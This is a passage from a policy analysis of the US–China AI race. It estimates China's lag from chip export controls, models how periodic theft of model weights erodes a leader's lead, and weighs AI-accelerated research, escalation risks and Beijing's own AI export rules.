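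American companies also help by supplying some of the data that trains Chinese models, according to the House report. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services also help those models spread. Customers abroad then bring in revenue without using China's own chips, which leaves more of those chips for research.

How far a rival would lag by its own work therefore depends heavily on American export policy. IFP, an American think tank, estimated the American advantage in AI chips made in 2026 under different policies. The last two columns below scale Parrack's lab ratio in proportion to each change in that advantage and convert the result into months with the formula above.

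| Policy | American advantage | Leading labs | Lag from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times | 8 to 19 times | 11 to 15 months |
| Chips in place now | About 9 times | 3.5 times | 6.5 months |
| Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 | 6.7 to 1.2 times | 2.6 to 0.5 times | From 5 months to a Chinese lead |

The first and third rows describe one year's chips, and labs also use older ones. But Bogaart and colleagues report that yearly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year, so at any time the chips from the last twelve months make up about 60 percent of the total. A policy that lasted two years would therefore move the lag most of the way to the figures in those rows. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that selling China three million H200s would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself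 until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### What the controls have done so far

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. The Chinese lag did not grow over that period and, if anything, shrank from an average of seven months to five or six in 2026.

China's progress so far is a poor test of whether export controls work, because the controls leaked so badly. RAND lists the failures. Nvidia altered its chips slightly to comply with the first rules, and DeepSeek rose to prominence using the results, the A800 and H800. Another Nvidia chip, the H20, was legal to sell to China until 2025. TSMC made 3 million dies for Huawei, and Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory after word of a coming ban got out five months early. Smuggled and rented chips added to the supply. China kept up while it had plenty of foreign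 chips, and nobody knows how it would do without them.

RAND also explains why effective controls might take time to show up in the measured lag. A country with a tenth of the chips can still put enough of them into one flagship model, but it cannot train many models at once and also serve hundreds of millions of customers, as Moonshot found when it released Kimi K3. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that the chip shortage, along with Beijing's priorities, has pushed Chinese developers to compete on things other than raw capability, so part of the lag may be a choice.

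The latest rule could have a larger effect because it targets rented chips, which an American ally or a cautious bank can cut off at once. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Without its overseas compute, Moonshot expects to release major models at most half as often. If a developer is five months behind on the day of each release, its average lag is eight months if it releases every six months and eleven months if it releases once a year. Other Chinese labs' releases would fill some of the gap.

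### What forecasters expected

RAND's commentary, published in spring 2025, predicted that China would likely match American models that year. Chinese developers got no closer than about four months behind overall, but they did catch up on some public tests. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, beat GPT-5 on school mathematics. RAND's larger argument, that the American advantage would lie in the total amount of AI the country could run, has held up better.

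eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese industry leaders had become more pessimistic. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said that the gap might be widening. The gap in months was not widening, at least until the summer, but the gap in capability now is. Open-weight models have trailed by 8 points on average on Epoch AI's index this year, but K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 because frontier models have been improving faster.

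Epoch AI forecast in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, and that AI-assisted research might widen it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China falls well behind if Washington closes the loopholes in its controls, and catches up if it does not. Anthropic would gain from tighter controls on its competitors, but the IFP figures support the same conclusion.

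### A range for the own-route lag

Chinese labs' measured lag is five to eight months, but distillation probably saves them one to three months. Without it, the lag would be six to eleven months, with eight or nine as the best guess. The compute arithmetic, which does not use the measured lag, gives eight and a half months.

The range is a judgement, with perhaps a two in three chance of containing the true figure. If Chinese labs have secretly learned from a stolen American model, their lag by their own work could be up to two months longer than this. The lag could be shorter if Parrack's lab ratio leaves out many smuggled chips.

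The lag is much more uncertain by 2028. It could plausibly be a year or more if the new rule is enforced and Huawei is short of memory. Large sales of H200s to China, or the Chinese government pooling the country's chips, could cut it to under six months or end it. AI-assisted research could lengthen the lag even if nobody's share of the chips changed, because the leaders have better models and more chips to run them on.

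## How many months does weight security add?

If a rival would otherwise trail by seven months and steals a new model once a year, securing the weights adds about a month and a half to the leader's average lead. If the rival steals one every three months, securing them adds about four and a half months. These figures come from a very simple mathematical model, meant to illustrate how the gain depends on the frequency of theft, not to forecast it.

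### A simple model of repeated theft

The model uses three numbers, all in months. $D$ is the own-route lag. $s$ is the age of the stolen model on the day the thief can first use it. $T$ is the time between thefts.

The thief always uses the better of two models, its own best one or the stolen copy. Its own model is $D$ months behind the frontier. The copy starts $s$ months behind and falls a month further behind every month, because the leader keeps improving. After $t$ months, the thief's lag is therefore

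$$\text{lag}(t) = \min(D,\; s + t).$$

With secure weights, the lag would always be $D$, so security adds $D$ minus the thief's average lag. It can add at most $D - s$, because the thief is always at least $s$ months behind.

With $D = 7$ (within the range that evaluators measure for China's developers), $s = 1$, and one theft a year, the thief's lag drops to one month at each theft, climbs back to seven over the next six months, and stays there until the next theft. The lag averages four months in the first half of the year and seven in the second, or 5.5 over the whole year, so security adds 1.5 months.

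If the same thief steals a model every three months, the thief's lag climbs from one month to four between thefts. The lag averages 2.5 months, and security adds 4.5 months.

Suppose the follower would be 24 months behind on its own and steals the leader's weights once a year. Each stolen copy stays better than anything the follower could build until the next theft. The follower's lag grows from 1 month to 13 between thefts and averages 7. Security would raise that average to 24, adding 17 months to the lead.

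The general formula is

$$\text{months added} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(D-s)^2}{2T} & \text{if } T \ge D - s \\[2ex] D - s - \dfrac{T}{2} & \text{if } T < D - s \end{cases}$$

With $s = 1$ it gives these results, in months:

| Own-route lag $D$ | Theft every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
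| 9 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 |

Weight security is worth most when the follower's other ways of catching up are slow. When thefts are rare, its value grows with the square of $D - s$, because a slower follower gains more from each theft and keeps the benefit for longer. Blocking distillation might lengthen the follower's lag from seven months to about nine, which would raise the value of security at one theft a year from 1.5 months to 2.7.

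Chip controls have the same effect. Anthropic suggests that acting on both distillation and export-control evasion could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If a government did both but left the weights unprotected, one theft a year would shorten that lead by 5 to 17 months.

The gain at today's lag is small enough that clumsy security could cancel it. Security measures that slowed the leader's research by an eighth would lose it 1.5 months of progress in one year.

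### Where the simple model goes wrong

Besides running the copy, a real thief could keep training it and build its next models from it. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart when their models are equally good. If the thief kept developing the copy at that slower pace, it would fall behind by about half a month per month instead of a whole one. With one theft a year, its lag would then average 3.8 months, and security would add 3.2 months, more than twice the original 1.5.

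That probably overstates the thief's gain, since the weights file doesn't contain the leader's training data or most of its know-how. The thief would also have to get the stolen model working on its own chips. If the copy were three months old by then instead of one, a yearly theft would be worth only 0.7 months under the original model.

The model also doesn't account for the thief's shortage of chips. It gives a stolen copy of the weights the same value whether only a spy agency has the chips to run it or offices and laboratories across the country do.

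The average is also the wrong measure if one date matters far more than the others. A thief that times its theft well will be one month behind on that date instead of seven, so security would add six months to the lead that day, even though it adds only 1.5 on average. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on AI security in *Situational Awareness*, grants that the theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much. It argues that the important thing is to protect the weights of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across the board, when somebody builds it.

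A lab cannot wait until then to start securing its weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that moving from SL3 weight security, roughly where the leading labs are now, to SL5 would take about 12 months, even with a top-priority government effort. The lab therefore has to pay for most of its security while that security adds only a month or two to its lead.

### Faster progress makes each month worth more

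METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with what it calls the time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long skilled people take over it, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. A seven-month lag is then a gap of

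$$2^{7/3.6} \approx 3.8,$$

or nearly fourfold. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a follower seven months behind would manage about 7 hours. A stolen copy one month old would manage about 22.

Between 2019 and 2024 the horizon doubled only every seven months, so the same lag meant a twofold gap. Each month that security adds is therefore worth more now, although security doesn't add more months than it did then.

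These numbers are for tasks whose results a program can check, and models' judgment has improved less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. A follower whose models lag fourfold on coding may lag much less on choosing what to research.

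### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up work at a leading lab. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

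The central estimate is 1.9 times the old speed, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance.

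Outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but says that public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Part of the general speed-up also comes from reasoning models, which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found have improved roughly two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. That trend began before AI was doing much research.

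Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Weight security would not protect that information.

A twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' effective labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that increase. Capability grows with both computing power and better recipes. Only the recipes have sped up, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding recipes takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so today's increase must be higher still, perhaps ten times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report an increase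 of about twelve times.

### Does this lengthen the lag, or let one theft close it?

Faster research by the leader could lengthen its lead and increase the number of months that secure weights protect. If the leader's research ran at twice the old speed for a year while the follower's speed stayed the same, the leader would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old speed and the follower would make 12. A follower that began seven months behind would then need 19 months to reach the leader's position, and secure weights would protect nearly all of that lead.

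A follower would not stand still to that extent, because its own AI models should speed up its research as the leader's did, some months later. But AI systems need chips to do research, and Chinese labs have far fewer. The best Chinese scores had also kept rising at about 13 points a year up to October, with no sign of the American speed-up, so for now the evidence favours a growing lag.

A theft would hand the thief the leader's AI researchers, which is a much larger prize than it was two years ago. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55. Suppose the follower's own models make its researchers three times as productive and the stolen model makes them ten times as productive. Its research then speeds up by a factor of

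$$\left(\frac{10}{3}\right)^{0.55} \approx 1.9.$$

If the thief has only enough chips to get from three to five, the factor is 1.3. The first figure would roughly match what Anthropic has gained in the past year, though the thief would keep that gain only while the copy was better than its own models.

How far such gains can go depends on whether experiments become the bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that a twofold speed-up from added labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power limits progress. But the shortage could still slow progress later. Some training methods may also work only in larger training runs, which extra researchers cannot supply. If computing power does become the limit, a thief with few chips will reach it before the leader does, and one theft will not close the gap.

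According to *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (Wu, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, METR found that AI does not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though METR saw signs that it might. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

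### What the theft scenarios assume

The best-known story about stolen weights is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). In it, Chinese spies steal the Agent-2 model in February 2027, while the leading American company, OpenBrain, is still training it. An insider with administrator rights lets them into about 25 servers, and they copy about 4 percent of the file from each. The transfer takes under two hours. A cap on outgoing data of the kind RAND proposed would have stretched it to more than a year.

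China's leaders hesitate before stealing a model because they expect OpenBrain to detect the theft and tighten its security, so they may get only one chance. Taking the earlier Agent-1 would get them a weaker model, but if they wait, OpenBrain may become too hard to break into. Stealing Agent-1 would have sped up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent.

Six months after the theft, the Chinese developer, DeepCent, is two months behind instead of six. Under the simple model, it would have gained nothing by then, because the stolen copy would be more than six months old. DeepCent does better in the story because it has trained the copy further, because a spy keeps passing on OpenBrain's research secrets until August, and because the Chinese government has pooled nearly all the country's computing power to support it. The stolen weights therefore account for only part of the four months it gained.

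Despite the theft, DeepCent also works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of chips. Its AI systems multiply research speed by 10, compared with 25 for OpenBrain's. *AI 2027* expects the gap to lengthen from there. Even a two-month gap is large, because research at 25 times the ordinary speed would make about four years of ordinary progress in recipes in that time.

AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario, includes a similar theft by a Chinese lab more than six months behind. The leader is only about a month ahead of its American competitors, which would make securing its weights alone less valuable. A thief shut out by the leader could steal the runner-up's model and be two months behind the leader when that model came into use, instead of one. With $D = 7$ and one theft a year, this would still shorten the leader's lead over the thief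 by about a month on average. Securing the leader alone would therefore add less than half a month, while securing both labs would add the full 1.5 months.

None of this shows that a theft is likely. The AI 2027 project has run its table-top exercise more than 30 times. Because the exercise starts with China already holding the stolen weights, players learn what might follow from a theft but not how often one would succeed.

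### Is an unsecured lead illusory?

Parrack calls an unsecured American lead "functionally illusory" because China could take much or all of it overnight. Weight theft would cut the lead almost that fast. In the simple model, the lead falls from seven months to one on the day the thief gets the copy running. Distillation and copied secrets are slower, because the follower still has to train a model with what it has taken.

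The opposite view is that weight security hardly matters. Banerjee argues that stolen weights add little when open models are only a couple of months behind, which points toward this view, and the table supports it for short lags. A follower five months behind gains 0.7 months from one theft a year. Even when the follower is seven months behind, the leader keeps an average lead of 5.5 months without effective security.

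The two views differ mostly over how often weights are stolen. With one theft every three months, the leader loses nearly two thirds of a seven-month lead, and "illusory" is a fair description of what is left. With one a year, it loses about a fifth. A state that could steal the weights quietly in a routine operation could easily do it again. But a noisy theft like the one in *AI 2027* would probably bring the government in and make the next one much harder.

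One successful theft a year is a pessimistic assumption, since no theft from a leading lab has come to light. At that rate, with the measured lags of five to eight months, weight security would add about one to two months to the lead. If the United States also stopped distillation, the lag would be six to eleven months and security would add one to four. These gains could double if the thief can build on what it steals, and they could be much higher by 2028 if chip controls hold and AI research keeps accelerating.

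Capping outbound data can protect only part of a lab's lead, because research secrets take far less bandwidth to steal than weights do. Dean estimates that the difference is about a million times for a month's important secrets. He also expects around 2,000 employees at a leading company to have access to those secrets during 2026.

By Parrack's own argument, a theft would also leave the ninefold American advantage in AI computing power intact. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China put half of its unit into research and an American lab matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's remaining half unit. With a stolen copy of the best American model, China would have equally good AI workers but far fewer.

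## Would a secured lead last long enough for a rival to fear it?

A rival would have good reason to fear a secured lead in hacking, where a few months' advantage is enough to do damage. But today's lead is too short to give the United States lasting military dominance unless AI starts to improve itself quickly. China's developers are five to eight months behind, and secure weights would add only a month or two to the average American lead. Still, a government can't see its rival's unreleased models, so it may overestimate what the lead makes possible.

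### Why a lock can look like a threat

Securing model weights is usually compared to missile defence, which harms nobody by itself but could let its owner attack first without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Securing weights is also harmless by itself, but it prolongs the leader's advantage, however the leader uses it.

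In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to sabotage any AI project that might give a rival lasting dominance over them. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses they describe escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres, missile strikes and wider hostilities. They class the theft of weights as covert sabotage.

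Weight security is only partly comparable to missile defence. A missile shield takes away a rival's ability to retaliate, but weight security does not, because nobody can yet defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Weight security does take away one covert option, stealing the weights, and very strict security would take away others, such as tampering with a training run. A government that felt it had to act would then have fewer options between doing nothing and acting openly.

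Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to be secure against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they think security against a superpower is implausible and would raise the risk of escalation. In RAND's terms, they want something like SL3 and oppose SL5, partly because SL5 would require a lab to remove its many Chinese researchers and move the rest of its staff somewhere isolated.

In Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for much the same measures, including isolated data centres guarded like military bases, offices built for classified work and intense vetting. He thought only the government could provide them. Satellites can see a guarded compound, though not a cap on outgoing data, and China might take its construction for the start of a government crash programme to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly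 everything). Hendrycks and colleagues consider such a programme dangerously provocative.

### How long a lead has to be

Hacking is the threat that requires the shortest lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a government with a new model could deploy the model's new abilities in "weeks, not years". Firefox's developers, working with Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same bugs. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who said that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

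Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, replies that the advantage was very brief, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos at hacking and was on sale to everyone. This is a good argument that Anthropic had no monopoly. It is less reassuring for China, because an intruder can do a lot in the almost six months that, by Anthropic's account, Chinese developers needed to produce a model in the same class.

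Ordinary military power needs a much longer lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He puts the coalition's technological advantage at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least ten times the usual speed. At ten times the usual speed, matching the coalition's advantage would take a lead of two to three years. A seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary progress, and the month or two that weight security adds would be worth one or two years.

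Armed forces also take time to approve a model, so the lead in the field differs from the lead between laboratories:

$$\text{lead in the field} = L + d_{\text{follower}} - d_{\text{leader}}$$

A country's lead in deployed models depends on how far ahead its best models are and how long each side takes to deploy them. Graylin says that American approval for national security work can take more than twelve months, and that planners of the recent operations against Iran reportedly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. He says Chinese agencies have far fewer delays but gives no figure. If Chinese agencies took three months to deploy a model and American agencies took twelve, a seven-month American lead between the best models would become a two-month Chinese lead in deployed ones. Cutting the American delay to three months would add nine months to the American lead in deployed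 models, several times what securing the weights would add. This matters less for hacking units and spy agencies, which may not wait for the same approvals.

A single model may also not matter that much. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. If AI follows that pattern, the number of chips a country has and how widely it uses them will matter more than a few months' lead.

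A lead of months could be decisive if AI improves itself. Aschenbrenner thinks that in a fast enough takeoff, AI could go from roughly human level to far above it in a few months, and that the first superhuman systems might be able to shut down a rival's military by hacking alone.

Graylin doubts that any such lead could become permanent. He argues that AI has no finish line, and that a leader with a few months' advantage could make it last only by attacking at once with untested systems, which would provoke devastating retaliation. His argument is persuasive as long as the other side's nuclear weapons survive the first attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find hidden submarines and shoot down missiles, though he mostly has in mind a lead of a couple of years. The two disagree mainly about how fast AI can do research and build things, and nobody has evidence from a superintelligent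 system.

### Can a lead last?

Anthropic thinks a lead can last that long. In its better scenario for 2028, the lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, so China would not match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. Surprisingly, the measures Anthropic asks the government for do not include weight security, even though a successful theft would undo most of such a lead in a day.

Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets, which he thought could be as useful as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Two years later, Chinese developers are still only months behind. The labs never locked up their secrets, but better security would probably not have produced a lead of years, because DeepSeek built its reasoning model largely with methods it had developed itself.

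Graylin says the gap has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two or three, despite tighter chip controls. Two or three months is well below what Epoch AI and CAISI measured. He also recalls that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The comparison is useful because theft helped end that monopoly. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, notably Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it closely. Historians generally think this saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so perfect security might have made the monopoly last five or six years instead of four.

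The monopoly still frightened people while it lasted, including some on the side that had it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials later considered crippling China's nuclear programme. A lead that will soon end can be more dangerous than a permanent one, because the leader may be tempted to use it before it ends.

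Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can delay a competitor but no longer decide who leads in AI. Its evidence is largely about popularity. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Download share reflects whose models developers build on, but a government worried about cyberattacks cares about the strongest model, which may not be available to download.

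### Weight security or the whole package

A rival would judge weight security together with everything else the leader does to keep it behind. The simple model of repeated theft shows why. With one theft a year, it gives the leader these average leads, in months:

| The follower's other ways of catching up | Weights stolen once a year | Weights secure |
|---|---|---|
| As they are today | 5.5 | 7 |
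| Distillation blocked | 6.3 | 9 |
| Distillation blocked and chip controls tight, low estimate | 7 | 12 |
| The same, high estimate | 7 | 24 |

The last two rows use Anthropic's range for 2028. In both, the thief depends almost entirely on stolen copies, so chip controls can barely lengthen the lead beyond seven months while the weights remain easy to steal.

For China, stealing weights is a fallback that becomes more valuable as it loses other ways to get advanced AI. If American labs also stopped selling their best models, theft might be the only way for China to get anything like them. China would therefore have much more reason to object to weight security in 2028 than it does now.

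### What Chinese officials and researchers say

Chinese officials have complained loudly about the rest of the package. In September the commerce ministry rejected American accusations of distillation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A few days later the foreign ministry criticized a call by Anthropic's chief executive to curb China's AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

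None of these complaints was about American labs guarding their weights. An official could hardly object to that without seeming to defend theft, so the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that China does not mind. But officials did complain about chips and access to models, the issues that currently affect Chinese companies most.

China's private worry seems to be about exclusion. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a government that champions open AI in public but fears a closed American model that it cannot use. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that went viral in September. Liu asks readers to guess what society would look like "if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever". He fears that a tiny minority would have the best AI and everyone else would have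 feeble versions. Liu is one engineer writing about society in general, but he is worried about a permanent lead, as the missile-defence comparison predicts.

### Beijing guards its own models

China has also begun to control its own technology. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 8 July 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, partly because of concern about Mythos.

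On 21 July the Financial Times, citing two people involved in the discussions, reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models and the chips that run them (relayed in The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips*). Regulators led by the commerce ministry had consulted leading companies but had decided nothing and had no timeline.

They moved faster than that suggested. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), their Announcement No. 48. Companies have had to register certain transfers since that day, including licences for use abroad and sales of a technology's owner to foreigners. The main terms are:

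- The draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is above that line.
- It does not cover technology that is already public, and future open releases would get near-automatic licences.
- It does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces.
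- It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws.

The ministry told Xinhua that the rules were meant to prevent misuse and were not aimed at any country. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by 22 October, so the system has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing models.

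Unlike weight security, these rules bind the model's owner and do nothing to stop a thief. But they show that Beijing, too, regards keeping powerful AI out of foreign hands as ordinary self-defence. Beijing's most restrictive terms cover the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. That should make American weight security look less sinister to Chinese officials, though governments often feel threatened by defences they would consider innocent if they were their own.

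The reaction to Mythos so far has also been milder than Hendrycks and colleagues predict for a bid for dominance. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that worry about Mythos led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions, and that in September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's leaders may not regard a six-month lead as a bid for dominance.

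### Could secure weights calm the race?

A leader with secure weights can slow down with less risk of losing its lead. Suppose it is seven months ahead and wants to pause for three months of safety testing. With secure weights, it would still be four months ahead afterwards. If a rival had just stolen its model and was one month behind, the same pause could put the rival two months ahead, provided the rival could improve the copy at the leader's usual speed. A leader that expects a theft will therefore be reluctant to pause.

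Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one to two months would leave none. He wants the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months while AI is improving itself. Today's lead is barely long enough for such a pause. Anthropic also warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate.

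However, the leader might not use the time. American labs compete more closely with one another than with Chinese labs, and a lab that is seven months ahead of Moonshot may be only weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google. Securing its weights against Chinese spies would not reduce that competition. American officials also talk about keeping the lead rather than using it. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* plays a clip in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead.

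Security also shortens the lead it protects by slowing research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security against states would slow safety research a lot, along with capabilities research. Aschenbrenner argues that American labs working at 90 percent of their speed would still be much better off than labs whose every advance was stolen immediately. That would be right if theft were constant, but with one theft a year, a 10 percent slowdown would shorten the lead in a year by nearly as much as security adds. The tradeoff looks much better if chip controls have lengthened the lead or if thefts are frequent.

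Both arguments could be right, because the calming argument is about the leader's fear and the missile-defence argument is about the follower's. A secure American lab might slow down while China, unable to tell that it had, sped up.

### What is behind the wall

In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb test on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses this case to show how much harder it is to judge a rival's progress in AI, which leaves nothing to collect. Even with the dust as evidence, some senior Americans did not believe that their nuclear monopoly was over.

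China can measure released American models as well as anyone, but it has to guess how capable the unreleased ones are. The scores Anthropic published in November put its internal model about three months of progress ahead of its best public one. If no lab published such figures, a cautious Chinese planner might have to allow for a hidden lead of six months or more. That uncertainty is several times larger than the month or two that weight security adds to the lead today.

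Securing the weights need not make a rival less certain of how good the leader's model is. Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. A cap on outgoing data would stop a rival from copying the model but leave staff messages as exposed as before, so the rival could still find out roughly how good the model was. The full lockdown that Aschenbrenner wants would protect the messages too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest replacing some of the spying with inspections, perhaps by AI systems, not yet built, that would check a site and report only whether it is keeping to its declared limits.

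On present evidence, China would be right to fear what a new American model can do to its networks in the first months after the model is finished. It would also be right to fear being shut out when AI starts to do most AI research, especially if chip controls have stretched the lead to a year or more by then. But a seven-month lead is not enough to conclude that the United States is about to dominate China permanently.

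China might reach that conclusion anyway from Americans' public statements. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that if superintelligence would be as decisive as advocates of racing claim, China would be rational to regard an American project to build it as a threat to its own existence. Anthropic's *2028* looks forward to an "overwhelming AI advantage" for the United States.
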